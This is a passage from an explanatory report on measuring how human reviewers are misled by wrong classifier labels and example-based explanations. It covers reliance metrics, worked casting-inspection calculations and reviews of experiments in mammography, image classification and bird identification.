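To detect false priming, an experimenter has to know what the reviewer would have decided alone. Most researchers find out with a design from older work on human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls it the judge-advisor framework, because a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. With a classifier as the advisor, it has three steps:

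1. The reviewer examines the case without help and records a first judgement.
2. The screen shows the classifier's label, with examples for some groups of participants.
3. The reviewer makes a final decision, which may differ from the first.

The first judgement, the label and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight outcomes. Researchers have named them in several ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure reliance, distinguish a traditional view, an appropriateness view and a dominance view:

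| First judgement | Label | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
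| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

The name "beneficial over-reliance" in the last column can seem contradictory because the two views define "over-reliance" differently. In the dominance view, it means giving up one's own judgement for the classifier's, even when the classifier is right. In the traditional view, it means ending up with the classifier's wrong answer, whatever the person thought at first.

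Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced the appropriateness view, leave out the four outcomes in which the reviewer and the classifier agree from the start. If a reviewer thinks a casting is faulty, sees the label "anomalous" and scraps it, there is no way to tell whether the label affected the decision. In the other four outcomes, the reviewer and the classifier initially disagree. With only two classes, one of them must be right, so each disagreement tests whether the reviewer can tell which.

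### The formulas and a worked example

Write $n_{011}$ for the number of cases in which the first judgement was wrong (0), the label was right (1) and the final decision was right (1), and likewise for the other outcomes. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the reviewer's errors that they corrected when the classifier had the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct judgements that they kept when the classifier was wrong:

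$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{n_{011}}{n_{011}+n_{010}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RSR}=\frac{n_{101}}{n_{101}+n_{100}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The dominance view uses odds ratios instead. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, whose own experiment linked examples to more reliance on wrong advice, give the ratio for automation bias, where $N$ is the total number of cases:

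$$\text{Automation bias}=\frac{n_{100}}{N-n_{100}}\cdot\frac{N-n_{101}}{n_{101}}$$

A value above 1 means that reviewers abandoned correct judgements for wrong labels more often than they kept them.

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 castings in this way:

| Situation before the final decision | Castings | What the reviewer did | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | Kept the judgement | 62 | 62 |
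| Reviewer wrong, classifier right | 20 | Switched in 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Reviewer right, classifier wrong | 10 | Held firm in 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 8 | Kept the judgement | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 72 | 78 |

RAIR is 12/20, or 0.6, and RSR is 4/10, or 0.4. In the other 6 of the 10 RSR cases, the reviewer gave up a correct judgement for a wrong label, which is false priming. The automation-bias ratio is (6/94) × (96/4), or about 1.5.

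Accuracy still rose from 72% to 78%, because the label corrected 12 errors and caused 6. This does not meet Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. The classifier alone was right in 82 of the 100 cases.

The reviewer in this example switched in 60% of disagreements when the classifier was right and in 60% when it was wrong. Someone who switched at random at that rate would have done just as well. The reviewer's accuracy improved only because the classifier was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Two in three of the foundry's flags are false, so the classifier could easily be wrong in 20 of the 30 instead, and switching at the same rate would then correct 6 errors and cause 12. A reviewer is telling good labels from bad ones only if RAIR is higher than 1 − RSR, the rate of switching to wrong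 answers.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to classify 16 hotel reviews each as fake or genuine, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their own. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without highlights, RSR was 71.9%, which they took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But RAIR was only 29.6%, so participants switched to right answers about as rarely as they switched to wrong ones (28%), and were mostly reluctant to switch at all.

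With highlights, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR was 69.5%, which was not a significant change, though the data do not rule out a fall of about ten points. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected any effect of the highlights.

### Putting a number on false priming

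"False priming" is not a standard measure. In a judge-advisor experiment, the natural way to calculate it is to take the cases where the reviewer's first judgement was right and the label was wrong, and find the share where the reviewer's final answer was wrong. This equals 1 − RSR, or 60% in the worked example. The traditional over-reliance rate is higher, at 78% (14 of the classifier's 18 wrong labels accepted), because it includes 8 cases where the reviewer had made the same mistake before seeing the label.

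The count can both overstate and understate the label's effect. People sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice, so the label did not necessarily cause every switch. A wrong label can also do harm when it agrees with a wrong first judgement, because a reviewer who might have reconsidered now feels confirmed. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, associate that outcome with automation complacency, but neither RSR nor the automation-bias ratio counts it as an effect of the label.

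The rate also doesn't show whether the label or the examples led reviewers to abandon correct judgements. Separating the two effects requires a second group of reviewers who see the same labels without examples. If that group abandoned 4 of 10 correct judgements and the group with examples abandoned 6 of 10, the examples would account for the extra 2.

Many experiments never ask for a first judgement, partly because judging first can itself change how people use advice. The alternative is to give the same cases to a group that sees no output, and to compare the two groups' errors on the cases that the classifier got wrong:

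$$\text{Excess error}=P(\text{error}\mid\text{output shown})-P(\text{error}\mid\text{no output})$$

Suppose that reviewers working alone make the same 8 errors on the 18 misclassified castings that the reviewer made at first (44%), while reviewers who see the output make 14 (78%). The excess is again 6 castings, or 33 percentage points. Assigning people to the groups at random prevents differences in skill from distorting the comparison. However, the excess is a net figure, because if a strange-looking wrong label prompts one reviewer to look again and correct a mistake, that correction cancels out a case of false priming elsewhere.

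### When a single score hides the errors

An average score over all cases can rise even if people do no better on the cases where the classifier is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against treating the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

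Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each figure, which is partly why Campagner and colleagues object to RAIR and RSR. The RSR of 0.4 in the worked example is based on 10 castings, and a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. Their automation-bias ratio uses all 100 castings but does not really solve the problem, since its value still depends almost entirely on how the same 10 split.

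Measures of agreement are more stable, but they leave out the first judgement. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time. Yet in the MRI study, clinicians were far more likely to keep a wrong first judgement than to replace it with the AI's right one. The ratio for this self-anchoring, which mirrors the ratio for automation bias, was 6.94.

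Weight of advice suits numerical judgements better than labels. It divides the change in a person's estimate by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 30%, sees the classifier's 81% and moves to 60%, the weight is 30/51, or 0.59. The measure can detect a shift in opinion too small to change the decision, but moving towards the advice is only good if the advice is right.

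Rare classes also make RSR harder to interpret, because it combines two kinds of wrong label, false alarms and misses, and a reviewer could be good at resisting one and poor at resisting the other. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) used RAIR and RSR to compare AI models with balanced and unbalanced classes, and also counted how often participants chose each of three diseases before and after the advice. For the foundry, it would make sense to report RAIR and RSR separately for flagged and passed castings.

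### Ratings and proxy tasks

A proxy task replaces the real decision with one that is easier to test, most often predicting the AI's output. Yang and colleagues used a proxy task in their experiment on Bayesian teaching, where people guessed a robot's answers. The user study of AIDE relied on participants' opinions instead.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether either shortcut predicts how people decide. They showed participants photos of 24 plates of food, along with a simulated AI's judgement, correct 75% of the time, of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In one half of the session, the AI explained its judgements with four supporting examples, photos of similar plates that it put on the same side of the threshold. In the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

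For the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, but they trusted the AI more with examples (3.55 out of 5, against 3.40), and 62% preferred that version. For the real task, the researchers asked 102 people to judge the fat content themselves. The 65 who saw explanations gave these results:

| | Examples | Ingredient list |
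|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the real task, the preference reversed and 63% favoured the ingredient list, although people using it missed more of the AI's errors. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen it. Relying on the proxy task would have led to the better explanation, but only because people trusted it more there, which was no longer true in the real task.

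In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error anyone could see by comparing the plate with the examples. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the examples and the list because the AI was usually right. If people behaved the same way at the foundry, where only 32% of flags are correct, accuracy would be about 68% with examples and 59% with the list. In practice, they would probably become warier of the system.

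Buçinca and colleagues also had 18 people do the task with no AI, and they were right 46% of the time. If the plates the AI got wrong were of ordinary difficulty, people who saw wrong advice with examples did better than people with no advice, so there was no false priming on average. This comparison is rough, because the 46% covers all the plates and comes from so few people. The main findings are better supported, because the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same pattern.

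They attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a plate of food they can skip it and accept the recommendation. A third study, in which 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, fits this account. Eight preferred the examples, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them attend to the explanations. Inspectors who are asked to talk through their decisions in an experiment may therefore check more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift at the foundry.

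### What experiments usually measure

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies from 2018 to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR. Researchers largely agree on the two-step design, which 20 of the studies used, but not on what to calculate from it. A reported reduction in over-reliance can therefore refer to different rows of the outcome table in different studies.

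The participants are a bigger obstacle to applying the results to inspectors. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, and about a third used a simulated AI. Most also covered only a single session, while a foundry reviewer sees the same classifier every day and can learn where it fails.

The review lists example-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance, citing three studies. Three studies are limited evidence for a general conclusion, and the entry does not separate supporting examples from contrastive ones. Raees and Papangelis are more convincing when they warn that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

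### Models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the participants with AI. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They tested whether the models would rank the types of explanation in the same order as people had, but didn't expect the scores to match.

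A model can rank two explanations in the same order as people do even when its scores are far from theirs. If people are right 63% of the time with one explanation and 48% with another, a model that scores 20 points too high on the first and 10 too high on the second gets 83% and 58%, which keeps the order. A model that scores 5 points too high on the first and 25 too high on the second gets 68% and 73%, which reverses it. The order is preserved as long as the model's two errors differ by less than the gap between the human scores, so it is hardest to reproduce when those scores are close.

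The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.67 for the reliance study, which used income data and compared three conditions: no AI advice, advice with scores for each feature, and advice with two nearest-neighbour examples. People did best with the examples and worst with the feature scores.

A score of 0.67 is less impressive when there are only three conditions. Only four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly. Nine scored 0.5 because they swapped one neighbouring pair, and a random ordering scores 0.5 or better half the time. Still, none of the models scored below 0.5, which is some evidence of agreement with the human order. A second version of the reliance study, which used short biographies, worked less well because the models were so accurate without advice that explanations could help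 little.

Kenny and colleagues recommend simulated participants as a complement to user tests, for example to narrow down designs before testing them on people. A foundry could use them to drop the least promising screens. They would be a poor way to estimate false priming, because the reliance test ranked conditions by overall accuracy and did not ask the models for a first judgement that a wrong label could overturn.

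## Examples that only support the classifier's answer

False priming starts with the label. A reviewer who sees the word "anomalous" beside the bracket expects a fault and looks for signs of one. The dark mark near the edge fits that expectation. The reviewer may spend less time on signs that the bracket is sound, such as a mark that follows the shape of the part. The supporting examples then show three faulty castings with dark marks in much the same place, which seems to confirm the flag.

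That resemblance is weak evidence, since many sound brackets would also resemble some of the faulty castings. Suppose the examples look convincingly similar for 90% of the foundry's correct flags and 80% of its false ones. Convincing examples then accompany about 40 of the 45 flagged castings that are faulty and 76 of the 95 that are sound, so a flag with convincing examples is right about 35% of the time. That is barely higher than the 32% for all flags.

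A poor match is more informative. Under the same assumptions, 4 or 5 faulty castings and 19 sound ones come with unconvincing examples, so flags with such examples are right only about 19% of the time.

### A wrong label without examples

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which records how suspicious the image looks. In a 2023 experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a suggested grade with each image. The researchers had made up the suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. According to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

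| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong.

These drops do not directly measure false priming. The trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. Right suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions would have lowered their score by about 40 percentage points instead of 60. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical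 use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate is less of an objection for the foundry, where false flags are even more common than wrong suggestions were in the experiment.

The journal's publisher, RSNA (2023), reported that the team planned to use eye tracking to see how radiologists make decisions with AI. Another study has tracked the eyes of ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read unaided. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

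This is the most direct evidence that a label works by changing what people look for. It also includes a comparison with unaided readers, which the BI-RADS experiment lacked. The error it studied corresponds to a faulty casting that the classifier passes as healthy, and readers seem to have taken the lack of a flag to mean that there was little to find. Sánchez treats the result as preliminary because the study was small and its test set deliberately contained many AI errors.

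People also defer in this way to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Whether a warning helps

If an expectation causes the problem, weakening the expectation should reduce it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with a task that people could do well alone. Participants imagined they were clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour decided the answer.

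In the first phase, a simulated AI put a label above each of 60 pictures. It got 50 right and 10 wrong. The errors were all on one kind of picture, which in the first experiment had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the second phase, participants classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

The first experiment had 175 students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The second had 198 people recruited online, about half of whom read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the participants' average error rates on the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

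| What participants read about the AI | Errors with the wrong label in view | Errors later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: nothing about errors | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | about 14% |

The AI labelled the pictures with the colours reversed (60% dark and 40% light) correctly, and participants in the first experiment got only 5% to 7% of them wrong. The uninformed group's 29% error rate was therefore mainly due to the wrong label rather than the difficulty of the pictures. The second column of figures is more worrying because it shows that people who had worked with the biased AI kept making its mistake after the AI was gone. A reviewer who accepts many false flags on thin-edged brackets might likewise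 start to see faults in them unprompted.

Warnings reduced the errors but did not remove them. In the first experiment, the only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. On average, "20% wrong" worked better than "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. The general warning in the second experiment had a clearer effect (p = 0.005). The third experiment added people who had no AI support. The warning again gave some protection, but participants with AI support still made more errors than those who worked alone, which is false priming under the definition that compares people with and without the output.

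Knowing how often the AI fails is apparently not enough to keep people from following its wrong labels. The uninformed students in the first experiment estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group, but they followed its wrong labels most often. Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the wrong suggestions.

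Vicente and Matute also tested whether people resist an error more when it is a missed disease than when it is a false alarm, since a miss could leave a patient untreated. They found no significant difference. A notice that two in three flags are false would cost the foundry almost nothing and would probably help, but some reviewers would still follow the flags too readily.

### Wrong labels that look more correct

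In the experiments so far, people saw a label and no explanation. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, tested the effect of showing nearest neighbours with the label. Across two experiments, 349 participants looked at handwritten digits that a neural network had labelled. They rated how much they agreed that each label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

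Half the participants saw each digit with its three nearest neighbours from the training data, chosen by a twin system. The others saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so that both screens looked equally full. In one illustration, the network misread a 6 as a 0, and the neighbours were training images of 0s that looked like 6s. Ford and colleagues do not mention a class filter, but in this case the search returned only examples that supported the network's answer.

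| Average rating of correctness | Unrelated digits | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, experiment 1 | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| Wrong labels, experiment 2 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Right labels, experiment 1 | 4.67 | 4.73 |

In both experiments, the examples made people rate wrong labels as more correct but had no reliable effect on their ratings of right labels. An earlier study by the same laboratory found the same pattern. The effect was small, and the average rating of wrong labels stayed below 2, so most people still disagreed with them. Nearly every adult is an expert at reading digits, and Ford and Keane's later study of unfamiliar numerals tested how much this expertise matters.

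It is also unclear what a slightly higher rating means. Ford and colleagues suggest that the examples show the network working consistently from misleading training data. Someone who sees a 0 that looks like a 6 may find the mistake more understandable without believing the label is right. The experiments found a shift in the direction of false priming, but they don't show that it changes decisions, because participants were not asked to accept or reject a label.

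Ford and colleagues also varied how many of the labels were wrong: 3%, 30% or 60% in the first experiment and 4%, 12%, 20% or 28% in the second. People at the 4% level reported more confidence in the system and rated it as more reliable than people at the higher levels did. The next level tested was 12%, so trust could begin to fall anywhere between the two. The examples made individual errors look better but had no significant effect on trust in the system.

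In the first experiment, people who distrusted the classifier judged its labels less strictly. The average correctness rating for wrong labels rose from 1.23 when 3% of labels were wrong to 1.99 when 60% were. A single error among about thirty digits may stand out more. At the foundry, 68% of the flagged castings are labeled wrongly, so a reviewer who sees only those would probably come to distrust the classifier, but that might not help them tell which flags are false.

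### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 members of the public almost the same task as the foundry reviewer. Participants saw a photo, the label a neural network had given it and the network's confidence score, then judged whether the label was right. Some also saw the three training images from the predicted class that were most like the photo, so these were supporting examples in the strict sense. Other groups saw heat maps.

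About half of the participants judged photos from ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects. The rest judged photos of 120 dog breeds. The table covers ordinary photos, half of which the network had labelled correctly.

| | Everyday images: score only | Everyday images: score and neighbours | Dog breeds: score only | Dog breeds: score and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
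| Right labels accepted | 85.6% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.8% | 63.3% | 41.7% | 33.0% |

On the everyday images, the neighbours helped with both kinds of label. Nguyen and colleagues show why with a photo of a bird called a bee-eater, which the network labelled "lorikeet". The nearest lorikeets all had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Anyone could see this mismatch, which was good evidence against the label.

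With dogs, people accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect labels. The share accepted rose from 66.7% to 73.4%, although only half of the labels were correct. When the network mistakes one breed for another, the nearest images of the wrong breed can look almost identical to the dog in the photo. A dog breeder might notice the difference, but most participants couldn't, so the examples only made the wrong label seem better supported to them.

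Nguyen and colleagues also included adversarial images, which are photos altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. With these included, overall accuracy on dog breeds was significantly lower with neighbours (57.2%) than with the score alone (61.7%). On the everyday images, it was 76.1% with neighbours and 72.4% with the score alone. They report that neighbours were significantly better there than two kinds of heat map, but they do not report a significant advantage over the score alone.

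The effect on dog photos reverses when the results are weighted to match real use, where most photos are easy and the network is usually right. With this weighting, people who saw neighbours judged 82.9% of the labels correctly. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence score got 81.1% right, and people who saw only the score did worse than the rule. Neighbours made people more willing to accept labels, which helps when most labels are right.

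In the table's dog-breed results, neighbours raised people's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points when the label was right and lowered it by 8.7 when the label was wrong, so they raise overall accuracy only if at least two labels in three are right. At the foundry, about one flag in three is right. If inspectors behaved like the people judging dogs, supporting examples would lower the share of flags they judge correctly from 52% to 48%; if they behaved like the people judging everyday images, it would rise from 69% to 72%. These figures are only a rough guide for castings, because the experiment used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard photos.

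Even the people who saw only the score had some supporting examples. Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random images from it that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding close matches to a few typical examples. A foundry reviewer who had seen no faulty castings beforehand might benefit more from close matches, or be more easily misled by them.

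In a smaller test, 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision judged the everyday images. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw heat maps were right 68.0% of the time. None of them worked with the score alone, so we can't tell from this result whether the neighbours primed them. Their expertise was in how the explanations work, which is different from an inspector's knowledge of castings.

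### Examples that disagree with the advice

A search without a class filter can return cases that do not fit the label. In a bird-identification experiment with participants of varying expertise, Morrison and colleagues varied whether the example images matched the species the AI suggested and how assertively the AI gave its advice. In their summary of the study, Casolin and colleagues write that examples that did not match the advice were particularly deceptive. They infer that participants used the examples as a simple gauge of whether to trust the AI, instead of comparing them with the bird in the photo.

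A mismatch between the examples and the item being checked can indicate a wrong label, but it misleads the checker when the AI is right and the search has returned poor neighbours, such as examples of cracks shown beside a correctly flagged pore.

Examples that matched the AI's advice also caused trouble when the advice was wrong, and they misled people with expertise in birds more easily than others. This seems to conflict with the mammography results, where experience gave some protection. Bird experts may find a good match more convincing because they can see more of the features a bird shares with the wrong species. But the AI in this experiment was much more accurate than many of the participants, so it was sensible for them to generally follow its advice. This complicates any comparison between experts and novices.

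### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found that nearest neighbours reduced over-reliance. But Casolin and colleagues (2024) found that explanations with examples led people to follow wrong advice more often.

Chen and colleagues studied 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with the AI's answer, which was wrong on six, and thought aloud as they worked. Eight cases came with scores or highlights for individual features, and eight with the two nearest neighbours from the training data. The neighbours could belong to any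 class, and the screen showed each neighbour's true label and the AI's prediction for it.

| Correct answers | Alone | With feature scores | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases, so people with examples did better than either the AI or people alone. The published counts for both tasks show that when the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 18 of 31 correct first judgements with feature scores (58%) and 14 of 38 with examples (37%). Examples also led them to correct 10 wrong first judgements that matched the AI's answer, while feature scores led them to correct only three. As a result, participants' accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong hardly changed with examples and fell sharply with feature scores.

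Casolin and colleagues asked 274 participants, mostly psychology students and online workers, to identify birds in 12 photos. Participants made a first judgement with the help of a reference picture of each species. They then saw the AI's answer, which was right for 7 of the 12 photos, and could change their own. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other groups also saw either highlighted features, the two nearest training images, or the nearest images with highlights.

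| | Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | Right answers abandoned when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 41.1% | 11.2% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 16.3% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 20.7% |
| Examples with highlights | 50.4% | 27.3% |

The second column shows the rate of false priming, which is one minus relative self-reliance. For their main test, Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw examples and compared them with the group that saw only the AI's answer. Examples lowered self-reliance by between 1 and 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The harm is fairly well established but could be slight, and part of it may come from the crowded screen with highlights. Final accuracy barely differed between the AI's answer alone (66.9%) and examples without highlights (65.4%), because the examples also helped people accept correct advice.

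In a second task, participants predicted the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, they predicted its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often with well-matched examples than with highlighted features. People could tell from the examples which species the AI had chosen, but this did not keep them from following its wrong answers.

#### Different comparisons

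Part of the conflict arises because the teams compared examples with different things. Chen and colleagues compared them with feature scores and with people working alone, but had no group that saw only the AI's answer. Casolin and colleagues' main finding is about how examples compare with the AI's answer alone. Examples could easily lead to fewer errors than feature scores but more than the AI's answer alone. The food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues likewise compared supporting examples with a list of ingredients.

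In the bird experiment, people abandoned slightly more right answers when shown examples than when shown highlighted features, while Chen and colleagues found the opposite. This smaller, remaining conflict needs less explanation than the two headline results suggest, because the difference in the bird experiment was not significant.

#### True labels

Chen and colleagues' participants could see where the AI had gone wrong on similar cases. For example, the AI classed someone as a teacher, but the two most similar people were both professors. One participant noticed that all three biographies mentioned "sophisticated" art venues and correctly overruled the AI.

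The counts support this explanation. When the AI was wrong on the new case, participants abandoned only 2 of 15 correct first judgements if it was also wrong on both neighbours, compared with 6 of 10 if it was right on one and 6 of 13 if it was right on both. The warning was also reliable, because the AI never got both neighbours wrong on a case it judged correctly. These numbers are small, and the researchers advise looking at trends instead of significance tests.

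Casolin and colleagues left out the labels because feature highlights don't include them and they wanted a fair comparison. Their search did not filter by class, but in 10 of the 12 trials both neighbours belonged to the species the AI had suggested. Participants therefore saw supporting examples most of the time, and they could not tell from the screen whether the AI tended to misjudge similar birds. Of the differences between the two experiments, the missing labels seem the most likely to matter. This remains a plausible inference, because neither team varied the labels while keeping everything else the same.

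#### Thinking aloud, difficulty and participants

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud may have made their participants examine the examples more carefully. But the participants also thought aloud when they had feature scores, and still gave up more than half of their correct judgements when the AI was wrong. Thinking aloud could explain the advantage of examples only if it helps people more with examples than with scores. That is possible, since people given examples have to work out for themselves what matters.

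Overall difficulty is a weaker explanation, because people working alone were right about 60% of the time in both experiments, and the AI was only slightly more accurate in one than in the other. But the tasks were difficult in different ways. People can compare an income or a biography with its neighbours one fact at a time, while telling two birds or dog breeds apart depends on noticing the right detail in a picture. Checking castings is more like telling birds apart than comparing incomes or biographies.

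The participants' backgrounds may also have contributed. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants, mainly those with machine-learning experience, cited general weaknesses of AI as reasons to discount an answer. Students and online workers may be less likely to do so. In the bird experiment, the explanations differed in effect only among people who did well on their own. These people also had more correct answers to give up.

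#### Which classes the examples came from

The experiments also differ in how closely their examples fit the definition of supporting ones.

| Experiment | Where the neighbours came from | Labels on the examples | Effect when the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | No filter mentioned; the wrong predicted class in the illustration | Yes | Wrong labels seemed slightly more correct |
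| Nguyen and colleagues | Predicted class only | Predicted class | More errors caught on everyday images, fewer on dog breeds |
| Chen and colleagues | Any class | True label and AI's prediction | Fewer correct judgements lost than with feature scores |
| Casolin and colleagues | Any class, but both matched the AI's answer in 10 of 12 trials | None | More correct judgements lost than with the AI's answer alone |

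Only Nguyen and colleagues restricted the search to the predicted class. The most favourable result comes from the experiment in which neighbours from other classes could appear with their true labels, so it is weak evidence for supporting examples. Adding true labels to a screen that shows only castings labelled "anomalous" would not reproduce that result, because the class filter would have removed the healthy neighbours.

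## Examples from both classes

Contrastive examples bring the healthy neighbours back, so the reviewer can see whether they match the bracket as closely as the faulty castings do.

The foundry's 140 flagged castings show how much a healthy match could add. Suppose the search finds a close anomalous match for 80% of the faulty ones and 60% of the sound ones. Suppose it also finds a close healthy match for 20% of the faulty ones and 70% of the sound ones.

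| Flagged castings | Faulty | Sound | Chance that the flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| With a close anomalous match | 36 | 57 | 39% |
| With close matches from both classes | about 7 | about 40 | 15% |
| With a close anomalous match but no close healthy one | about 29 | about 17 | 63% |

A reviewer who saw only supporting examples would be left with an estimate of 39%. Looking for a matching healthy example changes the estimate much more, lowering it to 15% if there is one and raising it to 63% if there isn't.

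The same result follows from the odds of a fault, which start at 45 to 95. Each match multiplies the odds by its rate among faulty castings divided by its rate among sound ones:

$$\frac{45}{95}\times\frac{0.8}{0.6}\times\frac{0.2}{0.7}\approx 0.18$$

Odds of 0.18 to 1 correspond to a probability of 15%. The healthy match has the larger effect because 0.2/0.7 is further from 1 than 0.8/0.6. This result depends on the invented rates. If 60% of the faulty castings also had a close healthy match, finding one would lower the chance only from 39% to 35%.

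Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two matches are independent within each class. Under this assumption, a faulty casting with a close anomalous match is as likely as other faulty castings to have a close healthy match, and the same goes for sound castings. Real castings would probably violate this assumption, since a bracket with a dark mark tends to resemble marked castings of both kinds.

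In this example, the conclusion holds anyway. Only 9 of the 45 faulty castings have a close healthy match, so at most 9 can have both kinds of match. Among the sound castings, 60% have one kind and 70% have the other, so at least 30% (about 28) must have both. So a flag with both has at most a 24% chance of being right, however the matches overlap.

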